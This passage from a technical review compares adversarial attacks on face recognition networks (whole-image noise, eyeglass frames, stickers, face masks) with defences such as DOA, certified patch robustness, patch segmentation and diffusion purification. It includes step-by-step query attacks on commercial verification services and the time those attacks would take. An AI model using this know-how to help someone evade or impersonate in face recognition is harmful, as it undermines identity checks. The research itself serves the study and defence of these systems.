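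An open-set test avoids this problem. The group used a second FaceNet, trained on different photographs, to attack the first, and PGD succeeded 94% of the time. It succeeded only about half the time between ArcFace networks that shared their training data but had different numbers of layers. So architecture does seem to matter more than data, at least for PGD.

### Why small changes transferred better

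Some of PGD's lead comes from techniques that Tong and colleagues added to help attacks transfer. They attacked several networks together and used momentum, which carries part of the direction of earlier steps into each new step. Researchers had developed these techniques mainly for norm-bounded attacks.

The next table shows how much the techniques helped an attacker who knew only the training data. The first figure is for an attack without momentum on a single substitute network, and the second is for an attack with momentum on four.

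| Target | PGD | Frames | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 8% → 51% | 17% → 28% | 2% → 6% | 18% → 32% |
| FaceNet | 42% → 83% | 8% → 16% | 0% → 1% | 26% → 42% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 42% → 92% | 2% → 6% | 0% → 1% | 21% → 33% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 35% → 90% | 5% → 12% | 0% → 1% | 28% → 36% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 32% → 78% | 2% → 3% | 0% → 4% | 22% → 36% |

The techniques raised PGD's results by 41 to 55 points, but those of frames by at most 11. On VGGFace, PGD was weaker than frames until the techniques were applied. On the other four networks, it was already stronger. The group left improving transfer for frames and stickers as an open problem.

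Using *RobFR*, a benchmark for testing face recognition against small changes, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that different networks rely on different parts of the same face. An attack computed on one network therefore tends to concentrate on regions that another may largely ignore, which may help explain why frames transfer so badly.

To fix this, they covered four 7 × 7 pixel squares of the face at each step of the attack, centred on randomly chosen landmarks such as the eyes and nose, and computed the gradient from the rest. This pushed the attack to use the whole face, and it transferred better than the ordinary iterative attacks. An attacker confined to eyeglass frames can't spread the changes this way, even if the target network relies little on that area.

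### The order reverses on an open-set system

On the open-set version of VGGFace, an attacker with zero knowledge did much better with frames than with PGD.

| Dodging, zero knowledge, open-set | PGD | Frames | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 26% | 79% | 56% | 67% |
| FaceNet | 55% | 54% | 13% | 62% |

Tong and colleagues conclude from results like these that open-set systems are more vulnerable. But an open-set dodger doesn't have to resemble anybody else, so anything that covers part of the face may lower the similarity enough to avoid a match. The strict threshold in these tests made dodging easier still.

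The tables don't include ordinary glasses or a plain cloth mask, which would be the obvious controls. Impersonation is a rough substitute, because hiding part of a face doesn't normally make it resemble a chosen stranger. In open-set impersonation with an unknown target, the masked attacks usually succeeded less than 10% of the time. Much of the 79% may therefore come from covering the area around the eyes rather than from the pattern.

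The 79% also looks unusual among the group's results. When they attacked six open-set networks using one substitute network at a time, frames and stickers mostly succeeded only about 20% of the time. The reversal shows that PGD doesn't always transfer better, but it is weak evidence that frames usually do better against open-set systems.

### One pattern for several faces

Tong and colleagues also tested universal perturbations. They computed one pattern for a batch of N faces by solving

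$$\max_{\delta}\; \min_{i=1,\dots,N}\; L\big(S(x_i + M\delta),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

At each step, the attack finds the face in the batch with the lowest loss, the one the system still recognises most confidently, and changes the pattern to raise that loss. On the closed-set ArcFace with 101 layers, dodging succeeded less often as the batch grew.

| Faces sharing one pattern | PGD | Frames | Stickers | Face mask |
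|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 98% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 91% | 71% | 15% | 92% |
| 10 | 24% | 19% | 3% | 90% |
| 20 | 3% | 2% | 0% | 67% |

PGD makes small changes across the whole image, while frames make large changes in a small area, yet their effectiveness declined by almost the same amount. Only the face mask kept working. A large change in a small area is evidently not enough to make a pattern universal.

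The face mask figures for this network are identical to those for the 18-layer ArcFace at all four batch sizes, so one row may be a copying error, but the general result doesn't depend on it. With 20 faces per pattern, the masks succeeded 56% of the time on VGGFace, 72% on the 50-layer ArcFace and 91% on FaceNet.

Covering the lower face cannot explain all of this. An adversarial mask computed without knowledge of the 101-layer ArcFace covered just as much of the face and succeeded 26% of the time. If a plain mask has no larger effect than that, the pattern accounts for at least 41 of the 67 points.

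The low figures for the other attacks may partly reflect how the group computed them. Each step improves the attack only on the hardest face, so one face that the attack can't change could use up most of the steps. An attack that raised the average loss might have worked on more faces. PGD also had only 40 steps for 20 faces, an average of two per face, compared with ten for the masked attacks. The shortage of steps is not the whole explanation, because frames and stickers had the full 200 steps and still did poorly.

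The batches also came from the test photographs, so the results show whether one pattern can work for 20 known faces. This is easier than making one that works for strangers, which was the goal of the 2016 frames.

Shared patterns remained much more effective on open-set systems. With 20 faces per pattern, frames succeeded 62% to 100% of the time and face masks 92% to 100%, compared with 2% to 53% for PGD. Stickers succeeded at least 90% of the time on four networks. The table gives 0% for the fifth, the 50-layer ArcFace, but this is probably a misprint, since the rate with ten faces per pattern was 100%.

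### Several differences at once

These comparisons test both kinds of attack on the same networks, but they don't show what makes one attack stronger than another. Moving from PGD to frames changes the size bound, the area, the position on the face and the number of steps. Moving to the face mask also replaces a fine pattern with a coarse one.

Some pairs of attacks differ in fewer ways. Frames and stickers have the same size bound, the same number of steps and equally fine patterns, but differ in area and position. The stickers cover roughly three times the area of the original eyeglass frames, yet they transferred less well to four of the five closed-set networks. The group had chosen the cheeks and forehead for the stickers as less important parts of the face. This result suggests that position can matter more than area.

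But position isn't decisive everywhere. On the open-set ArcFace with 101 layers, shared stickers succeeded 97% of the time and shared frames 65%.

Stickers and face masks cover similar shares of the image, but face masks transferred far better to the closed-set networks. Their coarse pattern or their position over the nose and mouth could explain the difference. Testing a fine pattern on the face mask, or coarse squares on the cheeks, would have helped separate the two explanations.

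### Changing the size bound alone

Yang and colleagues tested 15 open-set networks with attacks that could alter the whole image, varying the size bound ε. For each pair of photographs, they searched for the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded, then took the median across pairs. This median is the ε at which the success rate reaches 50%.

With 20 steps of the basic iterative method and full knowledge of the network, the median perturbation size ranged from 1.06/255 to 1.78/255 for dodging and from 0.77/255 to 1.41/255 for impersonation. Tong and colleagues used a bound of 8/255, more than four times the largest of these values, which is consistent with PGD nearly always succeeding in their full-knowledge tests. At that bound, the attack is too strong to reveal differences between networks.

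Attacks on larger networks generally needed a larger ε, while the choice of training loss mattered less. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs were not reliably more resistant. Training on attacked images raised the median for dodging to about ten steps but lowered accuracy on unattacked photographs from 98% or more to between 85% and 91%.

Impersonation needed a smaller ε than dodging on 14 of the 15 networks, although Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as the harder goal. This is probably because the thresholds were loose. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each network its highest accuracy, which for one ArcFace model corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.28.

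The benchmark left out patches. Yang and colleagues argue that a patch's effect depends on its position, shape and scale on each face, which makes a fair comparison over thousands of varied photographs difficult. This concern is reasonable, but excluding patches leaves out the attacks that someone could wear. They also describe FACESEC as a test of patch attacks, which overlooks its PGD results.

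### Size and area on one small network

Wu and colleagues varied the size bound and the spatial mask, in separate experiments, on a VGGFace network that recognised ten people. Under 20 steps of PGD on the whole image, accuracy fell from 98.94% without an attack to 44.04% at a size bound of 2/255, 1.70% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255.

In the other experiment, they did not limit the size of the change and enlarged a square patch. Accuracy fell from 99.30% without a patch to 80.69% when the patch covered 5% of the image, 41.21% at 10%, 19.41% at 15%, 9.76% at 20% and 5.75% at 25%.

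By the earlier break-even calculation, noise of 2/255 matches a patch covering about 1.6% of the image. In these experiments, a patch had to cover about 10%, six times the calculated area, to reduce accuracy by a similar amount. However, the patch attack was much harder. The group designed the patch from 27 photographs, placed it at random positions and angles, and aimed for one target identity. They computed the noise separately for each photograph and accepted any wrong answer. The two curves show that noise size and patch area both matter, but they don't show how much of one is equivalent to a given amount of the other.

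### Changing the size bound inside a fixed mask

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner experiment in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, keeping the eyeglass mask fixed and varying only ε. They computed the attacks on ArcFace, then used 200 pairs of people to test whether the attacks also made two other networks, FaceNet and CosFace, accept one person as another.

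As ε increased, the success rate on the other two networks rose, peaked at around 40/255, and then fell. Every pattern allowed at 40/255 is also allowed at 255/255, but the attack searches only for patterns that work on ArcFace. With more freedom, it finds patterns that depend on details of that network and have little effect on others. Xiao and colleagues call this overfitting.

Given this result, Tong and colleagues' low transfer rates may underestimate what a frame attack can do, because they set ε to 255/255 for their frames. A bound of 40/255 inside the mask would be a fairer test, although the two groups used different networks and goals.

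This bound limits the change from the attacker's own skin, so at 40/255 the "glasses" are a tinted copy of the face underneath and look quite different from the garish frames of 2016.

### The pattern matters too

Xiao and colleagues then removed the size bound and instead allowed only patterns that could come from StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic pictures of faces. The resulting frames showed pieces of a plausible face.

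On one set of 400 pairs, these frames fooled ArcFace, the network used to compute them, in every impersonation attempt. They also fooled CosFace 50% of the time, compared with 42% for the best ordinary attack tested, which started from a picture of the target.

They repeated the experiment with a version of StyleGAN2 trained on pictures of cars. These patterns fooled ArcFace 98% of the time but CosFace only 6%. Both experiments used the same mask and no size bound, so ε and M can't explain the difference between 50% and 6%, which shows that what the pattern depicts also affects transfer.

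In another control, the group used no optimisation. They cut the eyeglass-shaped region, including the eyes, out of a photograph of the target and pasted it onto the attacker's face. This fooled CosFace 31% of the time. Their ordinary frame attack, which optimised a pattern starting from the attacker's own face, transferred to CosFace at the same rate.

They also printed the face-like frames for one volunteer and three targets. Measured with CosFace, the volunteer's average similarity to each target ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.18 for the earlier method. Yang and colleagues put the threshold for CosFace at about 0.25. If that threshold applied here, the average would exceed it for only one of the three targets.

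### Later recognition models

All the published networks in these comparisons are convolutional, and the tests date from 2021 or earlier. Success rates varied widely even among these networks. When the attacker had zero knowledge of the target system, PGD succeeded 40% of the time on the closed-set VGGFace and 87% on two ArcFace networks. These figures therefore do not reliably predict how a later recognition model would respond to either kind of attack. Finding out would require testing both attacks on that model, preferably with several values of ε and several mask areas.

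## Defences built for one kind of attack and tested on the other, 2019 to 2026

By 2019 researchers had two well-tested defences against small changes spread over a whole image, but none designed for eyeglass frames or stickers. Wu and colleagues tried both defences against the frames, and they describe this as the first such test for deep networks in computer vision.

### Noise defences against eyeglass frames

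One defence was adversarial training with PGD. Wu and colleagues trained networks against changes in pixel values of up to 4 or 8 out of 255. Training at 16 made no progress, so they also tried a curriculum that began at 4 and repeatedly doubled the bound, up to 32.

The other defence was randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The experiments used 1,000 copies, and noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

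The target was the ten-person VGGFace network described earlier. The attacker knew the network, aimed only to dodge recognition, and had up to 300 steps to change the 6.5% of the image under the frames.

Neither defence worked well once the attack had run for more than 20 steps. Adversarial training at 8/255 did best, but accuracy fell below 40% under strong attacks. It also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs to less than 70%. The paper gives this drop as about 20%, but from the undefended network's 98.94% it is at least 29 points. The curriculum networks did better on ordinary photographs but much worse against frames. With randomised smoothing, accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and often close to zero under strong ones.

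The ranking of the two defences reversed in a similar test with stickers on stop signs. After 1,000 attack steps, accuracy was 62.5% with smoothing, 42.5% for the best adversarially trained network and 25% for an undefended one. Smoothing is therefore not always the weaker defence against visible patterns, although its accuracy collapsed on faces.

### Too hard to learn, or the wrong attack

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Norm-bounded attacks might be so hard to resist that training against them produces weak networks. Or the networks might learn to resist those attacks well, but eyeglass frames might be too different for this to help.

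To decide between them, they attacked the curriculum networks with PGD over the whole image, the same attack the networks were trained against. The table gives accuracy after 20 steps.

| Network | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.94% | 44.04% | 1.70% | 0% | 0% |
| Curriculum up to 8/255 | 96.17% | 93.19% | 88.94% | 69.36% | 9.57% |
| Curriculum up to 16/255 | 90.64% | 88.08% | 83.83% | 73.62% | 35.96% |

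Smoothing also did well against the attacks it was designed for. Under changes with an ℓ2 norm of 3, the smoothed network with σ = 1 kept 82.98% accuracy, while the undefended network fell to 3.19%.

The networks had clearly learned something, so the group favoured the mismatch explanation. The evidence is good but has a gap, because the appendix reports whole-image attacks on the curriculum networks, while the network that did best against frames came from ordinary adversarial training. Size alone could explain why smoothing failed, since the frames have an ℓ2 norm of roughly 49 by the earlier estimate, about 16 times the largest change in this test.

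### Training on adversarial rectangles

Their remedy, Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), keeps adversarial training but replaces the faint noise with a rectangle that covers about 10% of the image. For each training photograph, it works as follows:

1. Place a mid-grey rectangle at every position on a grid with a spacing of five pixels, and keep the position where the network's loss is highest.
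2. Fill the rectangle using 30 or 50 steps of PGD, within the bound of 255/2 described earlier.
3. Train the network to give the correct name for the result.

A rectangle of 100 × 50 pixels has 875 possible positions on this grid, and each one needs a separate run of the network. A faster version adds up the squared gradients inside each rectangle, then tries only the 30 positions with the largest totals, but it gave slightly worse results. Both versions train on attacks that aim for any wrong answer, so the defender doesn't have to guess whom an attacker wants to impersonate.

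DOA kept far more accuracy against eyeglass frames than either noise defence, although its training never included a shape like glasses. Wu and colleagues show this result only as curves, but Tong and colleagues later put the improvement at 80%.

The group also tested the defences against universal patches of different sizes. The DOA network in the table is the one trained with 100 × 50 rectangles.

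| Share of image under the patch | Undefended | Curriculum up to 16/255 | Smoothing, σ = 1 | DOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.30% | 94.15% | 98.83% | 99.30% |
| 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% | 61.99% | 98.72% |
| 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 36.26% | 97.83% |
| 15% | 19.41% | 28.85% | 33.80% | 97.18% |
| 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 24.68% | 81.24% |
| 25% | 5.75% | 19.02% | 16.02% | 24.19% |

DOA did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs here, and it remained effective against patches 1.5 times the size of its training rectangles. It largely failed against patches covering 25% of the image.

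The noise defences sometimes made small patches more effective. With a patch covering 5% of the image, the undefended network had 80.69% accuracy and the curriculum network had 48.26%. This may be because a network trained to disregard faint detail relies more on bold patterns, which a patch can easily supply. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and smoothing with less noise (σ = 0.5) didn't reduce accuracy, which was 81.05% at the same patch size.

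### DOA on other networks

Tong and colleagues retrained their five closed-set systems with DOA and attacked them with frames, stickers and face masks. The face masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five. On VGGFace, the network DOA was developed on, the retrained system kept more than 70% accuracy against frames and stickers but was very vulnerable to face masks. On FaceNet, by contrast, the success rate of face masks fell from 100% to 24%, while frames and stickers remained considerably more effective.

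They attribute the differences to the type of perturbation and the network architecture. For VGGFace, the area covered may be enough to explain them. The stickers cover about 20% of the image and the face mask about a quarter before warping, and DOA's accuracy in the earlier patch test dropped from 81% to 24% between those two sizes. Training with larger rectangles might therefore have stopped the mask attack. Area can't explain the FaceNet results, because the largest pattern was the least effective there.

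DOA did much worse in an independent test. *RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied it to MobileFaceNet, a small network that recognised 100 people. Accuracy was 3.15% under adversarial glasses, 24.58% under stickers and 1.20% under a face mask, even though the attack was milder than the usual masked one in that it could change each pixel value by at most 0.3 of the range. DOA also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to 80.07%, from 89.43% for an undefended network. Liu and colleagues were testing DOA as a rival to their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully. Even so, the results for ten people on VGGFace evidently don't carry over to every network.

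### Pairs that differ only in identity

DOA began as a defence for closed-set systems. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath trained an open-set system in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020).

The group started from a weakness in the training pairs. If two photographs of different people also show different poses, a network can tell them apart by pose and learn little about the faces. The group therefore used a generative model that stores identity separately from other features, such as pose and background. Given a photograph of one person, the model produces a picture of someone else with the same pose and background. The network then has to rely on identity, even when an adversarial patch covers part of the face. With these pairs, training worked with random patch positions and no longer needed DOA's search for the worst one.

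The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the system rates two images of the same person as more alike than two images of different people. Random guessing gives 0.5. The attacker knew the network and tried to impersonate someone.

| Defence | No attack | Eyeglasses (2.6% of image) | Square patch (2.5%) | Universal eye patch (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOA | 0.967 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.879 |
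| Generated pairs | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.893 |
| Generated pairs, no adversarial training | 0.977 | 0.590 | 0.695 | 0.657 |

The gain over DOA is small, and the test involved only 27 people. Most of the robustness came from adversarial training, as the bottom row shows. The method also saved little or no time. Training took 11 hours compared with 25 for DOA, but the generative model needed another 14.

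Arvinte and colleagues also tried an attack tailored to the defence. Because training compares real photographs with generated ones, they had the attacker imitate the generated version of the target. The eyeglass score fell only from 0.868 to 0.867.

The system did worse against dodging. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%, it withstood only 25.2% of attempts, and DOA withstood 19.8%. For changes to the whole image, the group tested random noise of up to 10/255, which lowered the score only to 0.965. Random noise is far weaker than PGD at the same size, so this test provides almost no evidence of how well the system would withstand a digital attack.

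### Two kinds of guarantee

A better attack could lower any of the accuracy figures reported so far. Some defences instead come with a certificate, a proof that no attack of a given kind can change the answer for a particular photograph.

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for the ℓ2 norm. If a share p of the noisy copies receives the same name, with p above one half, then no change shorter than

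$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and in practice p is a cautious estimate from a sample. With σ = 1 and p = 0.99, R is about 2.33. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, this covers a change of 1.5 steps out of 255 to every value at once. It doesn't cover two black pixels turning white, because that change has an ℓ2 norm of √6, or about 2.45.

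Patch certificates assume that the attacker controls a region of limited size and can put anything in it. Levine and Feizi's derandomised smoothing (2020) cuts the photograph into overlapping vertical bands, classifies each band with the rest of the image hidden, and counts the votes. If bands are s pixels wide, a patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + s − 1 of them. Each of those bands can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if the lead exceeds

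$$2(m + s - 1)$$

For bands 20 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, the lead must exceed 102 votes out of 224, whatever colours the patch contains.

PatchGuard uses a network whose internal features each depend on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few of them, and it masks those with suspiciously large values. PatchCleanser works with any classifier and covers parts of the image with a series of blank masks, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the classifier gives the correct name under every pair of these masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer.

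An ℓ2 certificate and a patch certificate don't imply each other. An example with two simple classifiers and an image of four pixels, each with the value 140, shows why.

Suppose a classifier gives the right name when an image's mean pixel value is above 120, and a four-pixel image has a mean of 140. To change the answer, an attacker must lower the total by 80. The smallest such change in ℓ2 norm lowers every pixel by 20 and has a norm of 40, so the answer is certified for every change with a norm below 40. But an attacker who controls one pixel can turn it black, which lowers the mean to 105 and changes the answer.

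In a voting classifier, each pixel votes for the right name if its value is above 120, and the majority decides. An attacker who controls one pixel can change only one vote, so the answer is certified against every one-pixel patch. But lowering three pixels by 21 each changes three votes. The ℓ2 norm of this change is about 36, which is within the radius where the averaging classifier is safe.

The shape of a patch matters as well as its area. A pair of glasses 160 pixels wide covers little of the face but touches 179 of the 20-pixel bands, so the lead would have to exceed 358 votes, and there are only 224. Horizontal bands would suit glasses better. PatchCleanser has a similar problem, because a rectangular mask large enough to hide the glasses also hides the eyes. When Liu and colleagues tested it on MobileFaceNet, accuracy fell from 92.70% without an attack to 63.21% under stickers and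 5.18% under adversarial glasses. These results don't contradict PatchCleanser's certificate, which covers only patches that fit under one mask.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the correct answer, from certified detection, which guarantees only a warning. A detector may warn often, and each time the operator needs another way to decide. A border gate could refer the person to an officer, while a phone would probably ask for a passcode. Research continues, with masking methods such as *CertMask* (2025) and *MRCert* (2026). *MRCert* addresses the certification of images that already contain a patch.

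### Finding the patch and covering it

A system that can locate a patch can cover it and recognise the rest of the face. RADAP does this with two networks, a recogniser and a segmenter. Liu and colleagues first trained the recogniser on faces with randomly shaped pieces missing. They then trained the segmenter to mark which pixels belong to a patch, using adversarial patches with equally varied shapes.

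The table compares accuracy under dodging attacks. SAC (Segment and Complete) is an earlier defence that also finds and removes patches.

| Defence | No attack | Glasses | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 92.70% | 5.18% | 63.21% | 0.44% |
| SAC | 92.97% | 30.76% | 90.66% | 79.24% |
| RADAP, segmenter alone | 94.00% | 91.39% | 92.55% | 87.46% |
| RADAP, with grid | 94.01% | 84.72% | 91.28% | 83.55% |

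RADAP was more accurate on ordinary photographs than the undefended network because it was trained on incomplete faces. That training raised accuracy from 89.43% to 94.09%, and adding the segmenter then lowered it by 0.09 points. The segmenter worked on five open-set systems without retraining. Under adversarial glasses, those systems still accepted 80% to 99% of genuine pairs with the segmenter, but at most 6.5% with SAC.

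The segmenter is itself a neural network, so an attacker can mislead it too. Its final step, a hard cut-off at 0.5, has no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues had the attacker use a smooth curve instead, so that the attack could target both networks together. The segmenter on its own failed against this attack.

Liu and colleagues respond with the grid shown in the bottom row. It divides a 112 × 112 image into 64 squares of 14 × 14 pixels and covers a whole square if the segmenter marks more than 14 of its 196 pixels. To keep a patch visible, an attacker must now suppress nearly all the marks in a square. They report that this substantially improves resistance to the tailored attack. However, when the attacker does not know about the defence, the grid lowers accuracy under the glasses attack from 91.39% to 84.72%, probably because the filled squares also hide parts of the face.

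This approach has no obvious counterpart for digital attacks. Noise over the whole image has no edges to find, and covering all the affected pixels would cover the face.

Later research suggests that patches may become harder to find. *IAP* (2025) observes that recent defences look for regions with an unusually strong influence on the network, and designs patches that people can't see. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), which isn't specific to faces, reports that detectors remain vulnerable to kinds of patches they weren't trained on, and that a shortage of shared datasets is slowing progress in the field.

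*Embodied Active Defense* (2024) instead uses a system that views the face from additional angles before it decides. The system is not trained on adversarial patches. In tests with impersonation patches on faces, it outperformed DOA and SAC, and without an attack it was more accurate than an undefended system limited to a single view. The extra views also help with ordinary recognition, which may be why accuracy did not fall. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) extends the method. Neither method would help a website that receives only one uploaded photograph.

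### Removing the attack with a generative model

Purification is meant to restore a clean image before recognition. The best-known method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures. It adds some noise to the attacked photograph, then uses the model to remove that noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls DiffPure the canonical diffusion-based defence for images.

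Noise with a standard deviation of 25 steps out of 255 hides a change of 8 steps, but a frame whose pixels have changed by 127 steps remains plainly visible. Enough noise to hide the frame would also hide much of the face. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists slowness and poor results against attacks without a norm bound among the main limitations of purification.

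Even moderate noise does some harm. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Divide and Conquer* that adding the same noise everywhere damages normal pixels and can itself cause errors, so they vary the amount of noise across the image.

*DIFFender* (2023) adapts diffusion models to patch attacks, using one to locate the patch and then repaint that area. With this defence and no special tuning for faces, FaceNet's accuracy was 100% without an attack, 81.1% under the GDPA patch attack and 60.7% under RHDE, which uses natural-looking stickers. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) includes a physical test on an object recogniser, in which accuracy ranged from 73.8% to 80.9% as the camera's angle and distance varied.

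In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested DiffPure and DOA on two attacks that neither defence was built for. The attacks edit the whole face, for example by making it slightly older or turning the head, so they fit within neither the small size bound nor the small spatial mask. BoundStyle edits the face with a generative model of faces, while DiffPrivate uses a diffusion model and also leaves faint noise in the pixels.

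DiffPure raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points but lowered it against BoundStyle by up to 6. Similarly, DOA raised accuracy by up to about 17 points against DiffPrivate and lowered it by up to 6 against BoundStyle. Both defences helped against DiffPrivate, the attack that contains faint noise. This is surprising for DOA, which was trained only on bold rectangles, and it hints that patch training may give some protection against small changes. However, DiffPrivate combines noise with visible edits, so a plain PGD test would be better evidence.

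### Joint detectors of physical and digital attacks

Another group of systems aims to detect physical and digital attacks with a single model. *MS-MFAD* (2026) uses "physical" for attacks such as printed photographs and 3D masks presented to a camera, and "digital" for deepfakes and face swaps. These terms are misleading here because they refer to where the forgery takes place, not to ε or M.

Early datasets for this task merged existing collections, so a detector could learn which collection a picture came from instead of what an attack looks like. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) describes how UniAttackData reduced this kind of bias by including every type of attack for each person. UniAttackDataPlus later added more recent forgeries.

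*Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) reports one of the best results in a 2025 challenge, with an average error of 2.10%. This is the mean of the share of attacks that get through and the share of genuine faces that the detector rejects, so the detector could be rejecting anywhere from 0% to 4.2% of genuine faces. The model is small enough to run in real time.

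The challenge scored every entry on a common dataset, so the attacks were not tailored to this detector. A low error on photographs, masks and deepfakes would also be little evidence of how well it detects adversarial glasses, because the wearer is a real person in front of the camera and many of the usual signs of a forgery are missing.

Even a perfect detector would leave open how to handle the images it flags. Shapira and colleagues note that it can detect that an image has been edited but can't identify the person shown, and that rejecting every edited image would also shut out people who use beauty filters.

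### When the attacker knows the defence

Shapira and colleagues' own defence, StyleAT, is adversarial training on three kinds of image: ordinary photographs, faces edited by a fast version of BoundStyle, and edited faces with added PGD noise of up to 24/255. Training on the noise changed accuracy against BoundStyle's visible edits by only about one point, but raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points.

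StyleAT was tested against an attacker who computed the attack on the undefended network, unaware of the defence, and against one who had full access to the defended network. The table gives accuracy for one network, RepVGG, on a standard set of photographs, under DiffPrivate at its strongest setting.

| Network and attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 38.0% |
| StyleAT, attacker unaware of the defence | 88.9% |
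| StyleAT, attacker with full access | 50.0% |

StyleAT gained 50.9 points against an attacker unaware of the defence, but three quarters of that gain disappeared once the attacker could use the defended network. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 99.1% to 99.5%. The tests used 372 image pairs, all digital, and the strongest edits also made it considerably harder for people to recognise the face.

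Purification has the same problem. *TAIGen* (2025) describes an attack, DiffAttack, that breaks diffusion-based purification, and *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) designs changes to face photographs that are meant to survive it. In the second case, the attacker is the person in the photograph, who wants to avoid unwanted recognition.

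## Small changes where the attacker supplies the image file, 2019 to 2026

A faint perturbation over the whole image reaches a recognition system intact only if the attacker can supply the image file. This is possible when a website asks for an uploaded portrait, a bank opens an account from photographs sent by phone, or people post pictures that a company later collects and searches. If an app takes the picture itself, the attacker has no file to edit unless they can replace the camera's output with their own.

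Faint noise helps an attacker who supplies the image file when the picture must also keep looking like the person who sends it, for instance because a clerk compares it with the applicant, or because friends should still recognise the person who posted it. If nobody looks at the upload, an impersonator doesn't need small changes and could send a photograph of the target.

### Searching with yes-or-no answers

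Many systems reveal only whether two faces match, so an attacker can't compute a gradient. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, designed an attack that needs nothing more than this answer. It works backwards, from a large change that already succeeds towards a small one:

1. Start with an image that gets the desired answer. For dodging this is random noise, and for impersonation it is the target's own photograph.
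2. Draw a random change on a coarse grid of 45 × 45 pixels, alter only a twentieth of the grid's values, and enlarge the result to the full 112 × 112 image. Values whose changes worked before have a better chance of selection.
3. Add a small pull towards the attacker's original photograph.
4. Keep the new image if it is closer to the original and the system still gives the desired answer. Otherwise discard it and try again.

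An impersonator thus gradually turns the target's photograph into their own while the system keeps accepting it. The pull in step 3 is essential because, in an image with tens of thousands of values, a random change is almost at right angles to the path back to the original and so nearly always increases the distance. Without the pull, the chance of a successful step falls at least as fast as one over the square of the number of values.

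The attack minimises the ℓ2 norm and sets no ε. Every image it produces fools the model, so Dong and colleagues reported how much distortion remained after a given number of queries. The table gives their averages for ArcFace, converted to a typical change per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. The boundary attack is an earlier method that moves randomly along the boundary between the model's two answers.

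| Queries | Dodging | Impersonation | Dodging, boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 39.5 |
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 32.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Most of the advantage is in speed. After 100,000 queries the older attack is nearly as good.

They also attacked a commercial face verification service from Tencent, using ten pairs of photographs and up to 10,000 queries per pair. The service returned a similarity score, which they converted to a yes or no at a threshold of 90. The typical change was about 13 steps, compared with about 33 for the two older methods. A change of 13 steps is too large to count as faint noise. The attack had achieved roughly the same size on ArcFace with 1,000 queries, so the commercial system was considerably harder to fool discreetly.

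Sending ten thousand queries is feasible but easy to notice. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists the limits that commercial services set. Microsoft's free tier allowed 20 requests a minute, so the search would take over eight hours. A basic Face++ plan allowed about three a second, so it would take under an hour. A login page that locks after a few failures would stop the attack almost at once. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) add in *Breaking High Confidence* that searches in which each query depends on the last answer often leave a pattern that the provider can detect.

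### Attacks computed on other networks

Transfer attacks need no such search, but the target may not rely on the same features as the attacker's substitute networks. In *Sibling-Attack*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2023) tried to find more widely shared features by adding a second task, recognising facial attributes. Their substitute network has common early layers and separate branches for identity and attributes. The attack alternates between the branches and combines their gradients, so it can't settle on a pattern that exploits only the identity branch.

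The impersonation tests used 1,000 pairs of different people from each of two photograph collections, CelebA-HQ and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Each cell gives the success rate on CelebA-HQ, then on LFW. The rival attacks used two face recognition networks as substitutes.

| Attack | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling-Attack, whole image | 86.5% / 96.1% | 34.5% / 59.3% |
| PGD, whole image | 58.1% / 60.4% | 28.7% / 36.5% |
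| Generated patches (Xiao and colleagues' method) | 47.2% / 13.9% | 5.8% / 0.5% |
| Eyeglass frames | 4.2% / 4.7% | 0.1% / 0% |
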